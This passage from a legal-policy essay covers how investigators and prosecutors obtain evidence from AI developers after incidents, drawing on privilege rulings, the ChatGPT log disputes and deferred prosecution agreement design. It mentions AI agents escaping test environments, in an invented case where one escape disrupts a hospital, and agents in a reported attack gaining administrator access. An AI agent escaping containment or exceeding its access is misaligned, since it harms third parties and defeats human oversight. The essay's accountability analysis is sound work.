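The first is a memo of the meeting that approved the release. A product manager wrote it, copied in a company lawyer and marked it "privileged". It records the test results, who voted for the release and, in one paragraph, the lawyer's advice on the risk of a lawsuit. The company can black out that paragraph but must produce the rest, because it would have needed the test results and votes for the release even if no lawyer had attended.

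The second is a message in which an engineer warned her manager that the model's safety filter failed in one test out of twenty. After the attack, the manager forwarded it to the lawyer and asked what to do. The company can withhold his request for advice, but it must produce the engineer's original message in full, because sending an existing document to a lawyer does not make it privileged.

The third is an outside lawyer's note of an interview with the engineer after the attack. It records that her manager told her to stop raising the problem. In the United States, the company can normally withhold the note, but the investigator can ask the engineer directly what her manager told her, and a company that wants full cooperation credit has to disclose what the manager did. In England, the note would probably be protected only if the company already expected litigation when the lawyer interviewed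 her.

The engineer may also have asked a chatbot whether she could be held liable. In February 2026 a New York judge ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude were not privileged, because they were not confidential and no lawyer had told him to have them, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2026). An engineer who used her employer's internal model might have a better argument that her exchanges were confidential, but she would still have acted without a lawyer's direction.

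### Letting outsiders see trade secrets

US law protects trade secrets less strongly than it protects legal advice. A court can order a company to disclose a trade secret if the information matters enough to the case, and can limit who sees it and what they do with it. Federal officials who leak a company's trade secrets can go to prison, and freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold them from the public. The EU AI Act also requires regulators to keep trade secrets confidential. So companies often have good reason not to publish trade secrets, but rarely to withhold them from investigators bound by such rules.

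Developers can easily abuse the trade secret objection because outsiders cannot judge whether a detail is valuable without seeing it. For example, METR had to shorten the name of one of the main agents in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI treated part of the name as intellectual property. The missing part may have revealed something about the scale of OpenAI's testing, but readers cannot tell.

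For training data, the usual compromise is a secure room where investigators can search the data but not take it away. OpenAI set one up in San Francisco for the publishers' lawyers in the copyright case, with laptops for searching the data. The publishers reported nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week, and alleged that OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they requested and had shut down searches in progress. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and results from one machine. The publishers then spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself. OpenAI replied in August 2026 that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", and said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

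Whoever is right, the dispute suggests terms to settle before a search begins. The investigator should list the software in advance, and the developer should install it and show that it works. Results should be backed up daily to a drive the developer cannot alter. A neutral person should be able to order an interrupted search to restart the same day. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that model providers have no standard mechanism for disclosing evidence to outsiders, so for now each investigator has to negotiate these terms afresh.

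Courts in patent cases use similar rooms for software code and vet the experts who enter them. Each expert discloses recent employers and clients and signs a confidentiality agreement, and the company has a few days to object. An AI developer could reasonably reject someone who is advising a rival. But a broad ban on past or future work in the industry would leave almost nobody to do the job. A more realistic rule would bar experts from using what they learn and require a short break before they work on a competing system.

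An investigator can often answer a question without reading much of the data. To find out whether training taught agents to share passwords, for instance, an investigator could run a search for such episodes on the developer's machines and take away only the number of matches and a few short extracts. The search needs testing, because a result of zero could also mean that it did not work. A neutral technician can add invented episodes to a copy of the data and check that the search finds them. The technician should also keep the record of searches, since a developer that could read it would learn what the investigator suspects.

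### Checking what a company blacks out

METR offers a useful model for removing details before publication. It states that every removal by OpenAI that was important to the report's conclusions is noted in the text. METR and OpenAI looked for wording they could both accept to describe each cut, and curly brackets in the report mark reasoning that METR had to paraphrase. Readers can therefore usually see where something is missing and roughly what it was.

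The statement cannot guarantee that the report is complete. It covers only information METR knew about, and it concerns METR's conclusions about the agents. A detail that didn't affect those conclusions could still matter to a prosecutor who wanted to know what a manager had been told. METR also had an interest in receiving future invitations, and nobody without that interest compared the two versions.

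A neutral reviewer, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could check the company's cuts. For each cut, the company would state what kind of information it had removed and what harm publication would cause. California's SB 53 already requires something similar when developers redact the safety documents they must publish. The reviewer would read the original and check whether a narrower cut would prevent the same harm. For example, if a sentence reported that agents obtained administrator access through a particular flaw, the published version could still report the access but omit the flaw, at least until someone has fixed it. The reviewer should reject any cut justified only as "intellectual property", and should publish how many cuts the company proposed and how many it had to restore.

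### The fight over ChatGPT logs

Courts have worked out the limits on disclosing user data mostly in the copyright case. The publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the conversations were randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and education customers.

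In October 2025 OpenAI changed its mind and proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reported its argument that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered it to produce the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) asked her to withdraw the order and have the two sides discuss narrowing the logs, but she refused. Mondaq explains that she thought conversations without copied articles could also bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. An incident investigator may similarly need ordinary conversations to see how often a model behaves properly in the same circumstances.

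Judge Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he accepted that three safeguards protected users: the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and an existing court order restricting the use of confidential material.

Removing identities from user data is difficult. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users under numbers instead of names, and reporters identified one woman from her searches. People tell chatbots far more about themselves. But a company can also remove too much. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI cut so much from the 20 million conversations that Wang called the sample "unusable". They also say OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations originally chosen, partly because it had kept deleting logs, and that the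 replacements made the sample less representative.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from two existing collections and to agree with the plaintiffs on how to remove identities, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases. She also found that the company had not properly prepared the witness who testified on its behalf. Bloomberg Law reported that these conversations dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text. The publishers' July request for penalties was apparently still undecided in early December. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the main case was also waiting for a ruling in November.

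Most incident investigators would need far fewer than 20 million conversations. A random sample of about 300,000 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one example of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A sample of 20 million gives the same chance of catching a behaviour that occurs only once in nearly seven million. Random samples are also a poor way to reconstruct a known incident, because the investigator needs every conversation connected to it and hardly any others.

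### One user's conversations

This was the situation in the lawsuits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. Survivors, victims' families and the province are suing OpenAI. The company and Sam Altman wanted to keep the killer's ChatGPT conversations secret. On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered most of them released, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

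OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which limits when a service may disclose its users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. She allowed narrow cuts, including the removal of advice on making explosives and other weapons, and gave the two sides 14 days to discuss how to keep those conversations sealed. But she refused to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, because the chatbot's replies to a troubled user who said she was a minor were central to the case.

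The ruling does not settle how the Act applies to chatbots, because it is too new and depends too much on what OpenAI failed to prove. Another judge may treat a chatbot like an email service, which generally cannot give the contents of messages to private litigants without a user's consent. Police would then need a warrant. An investigator should therefore ask first for internal test transcripts, which involve few real users. In the Hugging Face attack, privacy would have been a weak reason to withhold the agents' transcripts, except where they contained data taken from other people's systems.

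European data-protection law applies even after a company replaces users' names with codes, because someone with the key can restore the names. The law requires a legal basis for disclosure and allows only the data necessary for the purpose to be disclosed. An American subpoena alone does not provide that basis, although companies may send data abroad when a legal claim requires it. European authorities advise companies to consider first whether anonymous data would be enough, then whether coded data would be, and to send names only if neither is. An investigator can follow the same order, leave the key with a neutral person, and set a date for deleting the copies.

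### Judging an objection

A sound objection usually includes numbers that someone can check. In the same copyright case, OpenAI asked for the *New York Times*'s records of its own use of AI, and the newspaper answered that it would have to review more than 80,000 entries for privilege. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) reports that the court estimated this would take over 1,300 hours, or about a minute per entry, and cost more than $1 million. The court refused OpenAI's request, partly because the records had little to do with the central question. By contrast, in a sworn estimate quoted by the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI's witness said that removing identities from 20 million conversations would take one engineer three to four weeks at a fifth of their time. That is a poor reason for a long delay, since it amounts to less than one full week of work, plus computing costs.

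The investigator can test such estimates by asking for a pilot. If the company says that reviewing a million transcripts would take a year, its staff can review a thousand while somebody times them. Claims that a search is impossible should come in writing from an engineer who knows the system.

It also helps to ask what the company would provide instead. A developer worried about trade secrets should accept an inspection in a secure room, and one worried about users should accept a smaller sample with the names removed. If it rejects every alternative, or agrees to one and withdraws when the work is due, it is probably stalling. OpenAI's reversal on the 20 million conversations fits this pattern, though the company may have sincerely reconsidered its users' privacy. A changed explanation alone is weaker evidence, since OpenAI changed its account of why it deleted the books and Stein was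 still not persuaded that it had forfeited its privilege.

The investigator can start work before settling every objection. Within days, the company can produce everything it does not dispute and list the rest, with a reason for withholding each item. A neutral reviewer can then read a random sample of fifty withheld documents. If most of the reasons are valid, the investigator can leave the other objections unresolved until a particular document matters. Otherwise, the company should have to review the whole list again at its own expense.

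## Writing and enforcing a cooperation agreement

Prosecutors and a developer can avoid many of these disputes by settling the questions in the company's leniency agreement. In the usual American agreement, which grew out of bribery and fraud cases, the company promises to cooperate and receives leniency when it signs. After an AI incident, engineers can't tell from a general promise what to produce, and a company that already has leniency has less reason to keep looking.

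### An invented case

Suppose that on 12 January 2027 a developer's agents escape from a test through a misconfigured connection and do no damage. On 1 February a vice-president who knows about the escape signs a certificate assuring a federal department that no agent has ever left a test. Because of the certificate, the developer wins a contract that earns it $50 million in profit. On 2 March agents escape through the same connection and shut down a hospital's booking system for two days, which costs the hospital $6 million. The developer offers to cooperate only after prosecutors learn of the first escape from a journalist. The two sides sign a three-year deferred prosecution agreement on 1 September.

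The charge is fraud over the certificate because the attack itself may not be a crime. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, under this guidance, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable.

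Prosecutors put the bottom of the fine range at $60 million. The developer did not report itself, so the department's policy caps its discount at half, or $30 million. It must also give up its profit from the contract. A fine like Cruise's $500,000 would be too small to divide into instalments.

### The statement of facts

The developer should admit what happened on each date, what the certificate stated and what the vice-president knew. Under the typical wording in the Department of Justice's *Data Systems DPA*, the company accepts that the facts are true and agrees not to contest their use in court if prosecutors revive the charge. The main alternative is a settlement in which the company neither admits nor denies anything. Companies sign those sooner, because an admission helps people who sue them. But if the company broke the agreement, prosecutors would have to prove everything from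 the beginning, and the public would not know which facts the company accepted.

Nobody will know in September why the agents behaved as they did, so the statement should cover only events and decisions. The developer should add a second part on causes by 1 June 2028, after the experiments.

*Look Before You Leap*, an article on these agreements in environmental cases, lists among their common terms a promise that the company's employees and agents will not publicly contradict the agreement. Usually, the company has a few days to disown a contradictory statement before it counts as a breach, and employees may still defend themselves in court. A broad ban prevents the developer's press office from later revising the public account, but it could also stop the developer's researchers from publishing a better explanation of the incident. A ban limited to the first part of the statement avoids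 this, provided the developer must also report any evidence that the statement is wrong.

### Records, the model and staff

The agreement needs both an open-ended duty to produce everything relevant and a dated list of records to produce. The open-ended duty covers records that prosecutors don't know about, but it is hard to tell when the company has broken it. The list is easy to enforce but omits anything its drafters forgot. Credit for cooperation should depend on the list. Standard American terms also require the company to log anything it withholds and prove that it was entitled to withhold it.

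To let investigators study the model, the developer could run experiments on request, admit outside researchers to its premises, or deposit a copy with a government institute. The first option is the cheapest and the hardest to check. A deposited copy would preserve the evidence if the company closed, but anyone who stole it would have a model that is good at hacking. On-site access is usually the best compromise. The developer would keep the exact version under investigation in working order until the agreement ends and provide 40 days of access, with two engineers to help. It would hand over the results of every run, including failed ones.

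Staff should be available for interview without a manager present, and the company should pay for their independent lawyers. Prosecutors already reward companies for helping employees get lawyers. In July 2026 the agricultural supplier Scoular settled charges that it had bribed Mexican officials, and the Department of Justice's *Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case* lists finding lawyers for current employees as part of Scoular's cooperation.

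### Who certifies that the evidence is complete

Scoular's agreement ends with two certificates, according to the Compliance Podcast Network's *The Scoular DPA Part 4*. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify that the company has disclosed all the evidence and allegations it was required to disclose. The chief executive and chief legal officer certify that its reports are accurate and its compliance programme is reasonably designed. Both certificates refer to the federal laws on false statements and falsified records, so an officer who knowingly signs a false one risks prison.

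Scoular's officers sign their certificate at the end of the term, which is too late to help an investigation. The AI developer should instead certify each delivery. The chief executive should sign because they can order a reluctant department to search, but they probably don't know how the transcripts are stored. The head of the team that runs the test systems should therefore sign too, unless that person was involved in the events. Each certificate should list the searches behind it and the known gaps, so that officers can sign honestly when records are missing and cannot later excuse a false certificate by saying the question was vague.

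### Paying for cooperation in stages

Prosecutors usually set the discount when the agreement is signed and can prosecute if the company later fails to keep its commitments. Ericsson received leniency this way, and prosecutors twice told the company that it had broken the agreement, the second time over its disclosures about Iraq, according to Compliance Week's *All Deferred Prosecution Agreement articles*.

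Alternatively, the developer could place the full $60 million in an account that neither side controls. Half goes to the government immediately. The rest returns to the developer in five parts, one each time a technical referee confirms a delivery. The two sides choose the referee before signing.

The developer loses 10% of a stage's credit for each full or partial week of delay. For logs and transcripts, the referee takes a random sample of events from the hospital's and network provider's records and looks for each one in the developer's files, much as METR did with the agents' messages. The developer earns credit in proportion to the share found, and none if the share is below 80%. The other stages earn no credit unless they are complete, because a partial set of approval records may contain only the harmless ones.

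The late developer in this table delivers everything, but its logs arrive four weeks late and its decision records two weeks late. The partial developer delivers on time, but the referee can find only 85% of the sampled events, and the developer refuses to produce the vice-president's messages. Its officers therefore cannot sign the final certificate.

| Due | Delivery | Full | Late | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
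| 15 September 2027 | Proof of preservation and an index of records | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| 1 November 2027 | Logs, transcripts and training changes | $9m | $5.4m | $7.65m |
| 15 December 2027 | Decision records and interviews | $9m | $7.2m | $0 |
| 1 March 2028 | Access to the model and results of experiments | $6m | $6m | $6m |
| 1 September 2028 | Final certificate, with every known gap explained | $3m | $3m | $0 |
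| | Total credit | $30m | $24.6m | $16.65m |
| | Fine paid | $30m | $35.4m | $43.35m |
| | Discount | 50% | 41% | 28% |

The more money depends on the result, the larger the sample must be. Each percentage point of completeness is worth $90,000 here. A result of 85% from a sample of 100 events has a margin of error of about seven points, or $630,000 either way. A sample of 400 halves that margin. The referee should count records as missing if the developer deleted them after receiving the preservation notice, but not if they never existed.

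Proportional credit alone would not make the developer hand over its most damaging document. Suppose it finds a message showing that the chief executive knew about the first escape, and expects the message to add $20 million to its lawsuit costs. Withholding one message among thousands would barely affect a completeness score. The agreement should therefore cancel all $30 million of credit, including any already paid, if the developer deliberately conceals evidence. Concealing the message would then cost $50 million if discovered, so disclosure would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was above 40%. The threat of prosecution lowers that threshold.

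Boards would know the highest and lowest possible fine before approving a settlement, and the developer's own conduct would largely decide where the fine fell between them. This is the reply to developers who will object that their boards cannot approve a settlement without knowing its price. Publishing the terms would also help other companies by showing them how much poor cooperation reduces a discount. Scoular received 25% off despite "certain deficiencies" early in its cooperation, and the department's announcement does not mention what those deficiencies cost it. The bottom of Scoular's range was about $13 million, so each percentage point was worth roughly $130,000.

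### Time limits and individuals

Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges. They have already filed the fraud charge against the developer, but the experiments may reveal another crime. American agreements commonly let prosecutors bring other charges until a year after the term ends, if the time limit for those charges had not expired at signing. Here that deadline would be 1 September 2031, months before the ordinary limit for the February fraud, so the clause would add nothing. A better clause would pause the five-year limit at signing and resume it when the agreement ends, which would give prosecutors until early 2035. The developer may reasonably ask to limit the pause to crimes connected with the two escapes.

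Neither version binds the vice-president, who has not signed anything. Prosecutors must still charge the vice-president by early 2032 or obtain a separate waiver.

The promise not to prosecute should cover only the company. The model clause in Law Insider's *Conditional Release from Liability* extends to subsidiaries but lets prosecutors use the admitted facts when prosecuting perjury, obstruction or false statements. An agreement with an AI developer should add that it releases no past or present employee, director or contractor. Some companies will want protection for their leaders in exchange for a quick settlement. Prosecutors may sometimes need to promise a witness immunity, but they can do so in a separate agreement that requires the witness to earn it, as Uber's former lawyer did by testifying.

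### Compensation and safety changes

A fixed payment of $6 million would reach the hospital faster than a lawsuit, which may take years to produce a judgment. Patients who lost appointments are harder to count, so a fund with an independent administrator works better for them. General Motors' 2015 agreement over a defective ignition switch allowed similar later claims, letting people who had bought certain used cars seek compensation for financial losses (Department of Justice, *United States v. General Motors Company*, 2015). The hospital and the patients should keep the right to sue after accepting payment, but the developer can subtract what it has already paid from any later award.

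The agreement should name the hospital. The charge is for lying to a government department, so the developer could otherwise argue that the hospital is not a victim of the crime. The hospital would answer that the department would have demanded a repair in February if the certificate had been true.

An agreement can set out safety changes as detailed instructions or as results the developer must achieve. Instructions are easy to check, but a rule about one kind of test environment may be obsolete by the next model. A required result stays relevant longer. For example, the developer could agree not to run any hacking test until outside specialists have spent a week trying to get an agent out of the test environment and failed. A few fixed rules about people are still worth including, such as requiring a named executive to approve every restart after an escape, and to see the safety team's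 written objections first.

The December 2026 guidance supports the emphasis on results. Smalley reports that, under the guidance, a company cannot prove its controls work just by restricting what an AI system can access and telling it to obey the law. Companies should be ready to explain what their AI systems may do and how managers find out about incidents. But the guidance creates no new legal duties, so prosecutors who want independent testing have to write it into the agreement.

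### A monitor who understands AI

Somebody has to check the safety changes for three years. Scoular reports on itself, as Boeing did before prosecutors found Boeing in breach. A consultant hired by the company knows more than prosecutors but depends on the company for future work. A monitor is also paid by the company but reports to the government as well.

The Justice Department has become reluctant to use monitors. In *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, Galeotti (2025) told prosecutors to consider the risk of another serious crime, whether a regulator already supervises the company, and how good and well tested its controls are. According to the lawyer Sean Tonolli, none of the Fraud Section's 2025 settlements included a monitor. An AI developer is still a strong candidate for a monitor under these criteria, because no federal regulator supervises its tests,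 and controls that worked on one model may fail on the next.

The usual objection to monitors is their cost. In 2007 the medical-device maker Zimmer expected to pay between $28 million and $52 million to the firm of its monitor, the former attorney general John Ashcroft. The outcry over these fees led to the department's first general rules on monitors. Galeotti requires a cap on hourly rates, a budget that the department approves, and meetings between the company, the monitor and the department at least twice a year. In the invented case, four specialists working 1,000 hours a year each at $600 an hour would cost $7.2 million over three years, which is less than a quarter of the discount on offer.

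Under Galeotti's rules, the company proposes three to five candidates for monitor and says which it prefers, and prosecutors can reject them all. Candidates must have no recent employment or other ties with the company, which promises not to hire the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends. In AI cases, prosecutors should also exclude people who own shares in the developer or a competitor, or who are advising one. Few experts would meet all these conditions, so the monitor could be an experienced investigator who leads a technical team. It would be safer still for prosecutors to choose the candidates, though they would need advice from specialists who have the same conflicts of interest.

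It is hard to judge how well monitors work, because prosecutors appoint them at the companies they trust least and most of the monitors' reports stay secret. Ericsson had a monitor and still broke its agreement. General Motors had a monitor for its handling of safety defects, under the agreement announced in the Department of Justice's *US Attorney Southern District New York Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, and prosecutors dropped the charges when the term ended. Neither case shows what would have happened without a monitor. An AI developer's monitor would be more useful with the right to inspect test logs at any time and to run an escape test without warning.

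### Who decides that the developer broke the agreement

Most American agreements let prosecutors alone decide whether a company has broken the agreement, after giving it notice and a chance to reply. Bourjaily (2015) objects that companies have little recourse when prosecutors use this power to extract concessions. A company can challenge the decision in court once prosecutors charge it. In 2007 a judge dismissed a cartel indictment against the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen because it had kept its side of a leniency agreement. But few companies want to risk an indictment to get a court ruling.

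More often, prosecutors fail to act on a breach. Public Citizen identified 21 apparent breaches that had no consequences, which suggests that prosecutors hesitate to use a penalty as drastic as reviving the charge. Gibson Dunn's *2015 Mid Year Update Corporate Non Prosecution Agreements and Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (2015) quotes a senior official who listed milder penalties: a longer term for the agreement or the monitor, an additional fine, and further compliance measures. The developer's agreement should set these out. The referee would rule on late and incomplete deliveries within 14 days, and prosecutors would decide only whether a failure was serious enough to end the agreement. Prosecutors would publish their reasons either way, so the public would know if they overlooked a breach.

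US judges have little role in these agreements. They must approve any pause in the trial deadline, as a court did for 36 months in a 2015 bribery case (Department of Justice, 2015). The appeals court ruling in *Fokker* bars them from rejecting terms as too lenient, but they may still check that the pause is really meant to let the company show good conduct. A judge approved the bank HSBC's 2012 agreement over money laundering and sanctions, then supervised how the bank carried it out. When a customer asked to see the monitor's report, the judge ordered the release of a redacted version. In 2017 another appeals court reversed him, holding that without signs of misconduct by prosecutors he had no role in supervising the agreement, so the report was not a court document that the public could demand.

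The developer's agreement should therefore contain its own publication clause. Prosecutors would publish the agreement, the admitted facts and the table of credit at signing, and the monitor would write a public summary each year. Companies prefer secrecy because it lets staff speak freely to the monitor, and some details would help attackers. A separate confidential report can hold those details.

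In the UK, prosecutors apply to a court, and a judge decides whether it is more likely than not that the company has broken its agreement. If so, the judge can either invite the two sides to agree on a remedy or end the agreement. Once the agreement ends, prosecutors can use the statement of facts as an admission. This process is fairer to the company and makes it harder for prosecutors to quietly neglect enforcement, though a judge can act only if they apply. American prosecutors could copy part of the process by asking a retired judge for a public opinion before ending an agreement.

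Victims in both countries have some rights, but they cannot veto an agreement. US law lets crime victims confer with prosecutors and entitles them to timely notice of a deferred prosecution agreement, but it does not mention non-prosecution agreements. In 2021 an appeals court held that one of Jeffrey Epstein's victims could not sue over prosecutors' secrecy about his non-prosecution agreement, because prosecutors had filed no federal charges against him. British victims have no general right to address the judge, although prosecutors must consider compensation.

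In the hypothetical case, prosecutors should show the main terms to the hospital and patients' representatives 30 days before signing, and attach their written comments to the papers for the judge. The hospital may know which logs are missing or which explanation is false. Neither group should have a veto, because victims may disagree with one another, as they did in the Boeing case.

### Signs of sham cooperation

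A company can meet every deadline and still tell investigators very little. Most signs of this also have innocent explanations, so investigators should test their suspicion before accusing the company.

| Sign | Possible innocent reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of files arrive without an index | The staff feared leaving something out | Withhold credit until the developer supplies an index, a working search tool and the 200 files it considers most important |
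| Records start just before the incident | The developer thinks the cause was recent | Pick ten earlier days at random and ask for everything from them |
| No record of who approved a test | The approval was spoken | Find out who allocated the computing power, then interview that person and check calendars and chat messages |
| Only junior staff are to blame | A junior employee did make the mistake | Ask who could have stopped the test, and interview each of those people |
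| Lawyers supply summaries instead of originals | The originals contain legal advice | Choose 20 summaries at random and have a neutral reviewer compare them with the originals |
| Witnesses use the same phrases | They read the same internal report | Ask what they read beforehand and who prepared them, then ask about details the report omits |
| Every answer concerns the model's behaviour | The engineers find it the most interesting part | Pay no more credit until the developer lists the human decisions |

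One sign may mean little, but if the developer fails several tests and each correction reveals something worse about a senior manager, prosecutors should stop relying on the developer's searches and send their own experts at the developer's expense. The original agreement has to give them the right to do this.

### The same design without criminal powers

A civil regulator cannot promise to drop charges, but it can put most of these clauses into a consent order, a settlement that a court or agency can enforce. The clauses on the dated schedule, model access, certificates, compensation and the monitor need few changes. The order should state that it does not prevent a prosecution.

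Suspended penalties can replace the staged discount. The Federal Trade Commission already suspends part of some money judgments when a company cannot pay, and the company owes the full amount if it lied about its finances. A state attorney general could similarly suspend part of a penalty and cancel some or all of that part in return for evidence. The partially cooperating developer earned 55.5% of the available credit in the criminal case. If it agreed to a $20 million civil penalty with $10 million suspended, the state would cancel $5.55 million on the same scale and collect $14.45 million.

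Many regulators can impose only smaller penalties. California's SB 53, for example, caps them at $1 million per violation, which would barely cover the cost of a referee. These regulators can offer to shorten the order instead. An order might start with ten years of outside audits and lose one year for each verified delivery, up to five years. An agency that issues permits can offer a stronger incentive by restoring permission to operate in stages.

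Companies usually settle with civil regulators without admitting anything. The regulator should press the company to agree to a statement of facts. If the company would otherwise refuse, the regulator could accept a term that allows those facts to be used only to enforce the order. Private plaintiffs could then read the facts but would have to prove them independently.

A court-approved consent order is stronger than a deferred prosecution agreement in one respect. If the developer stops delivering what it agreed to, the regulator can ask a judge to hold it in contempt. The judge decides whether the developer broke the order and can fine it for each day of delay, which is a more believable threat than reviving a criminal charge. Someone who knowingly signs a false certificate can still go to prison, because knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime even if the agency itself cannot prosecute.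 A state regulator should ask for the certificate under penalty of perjury.
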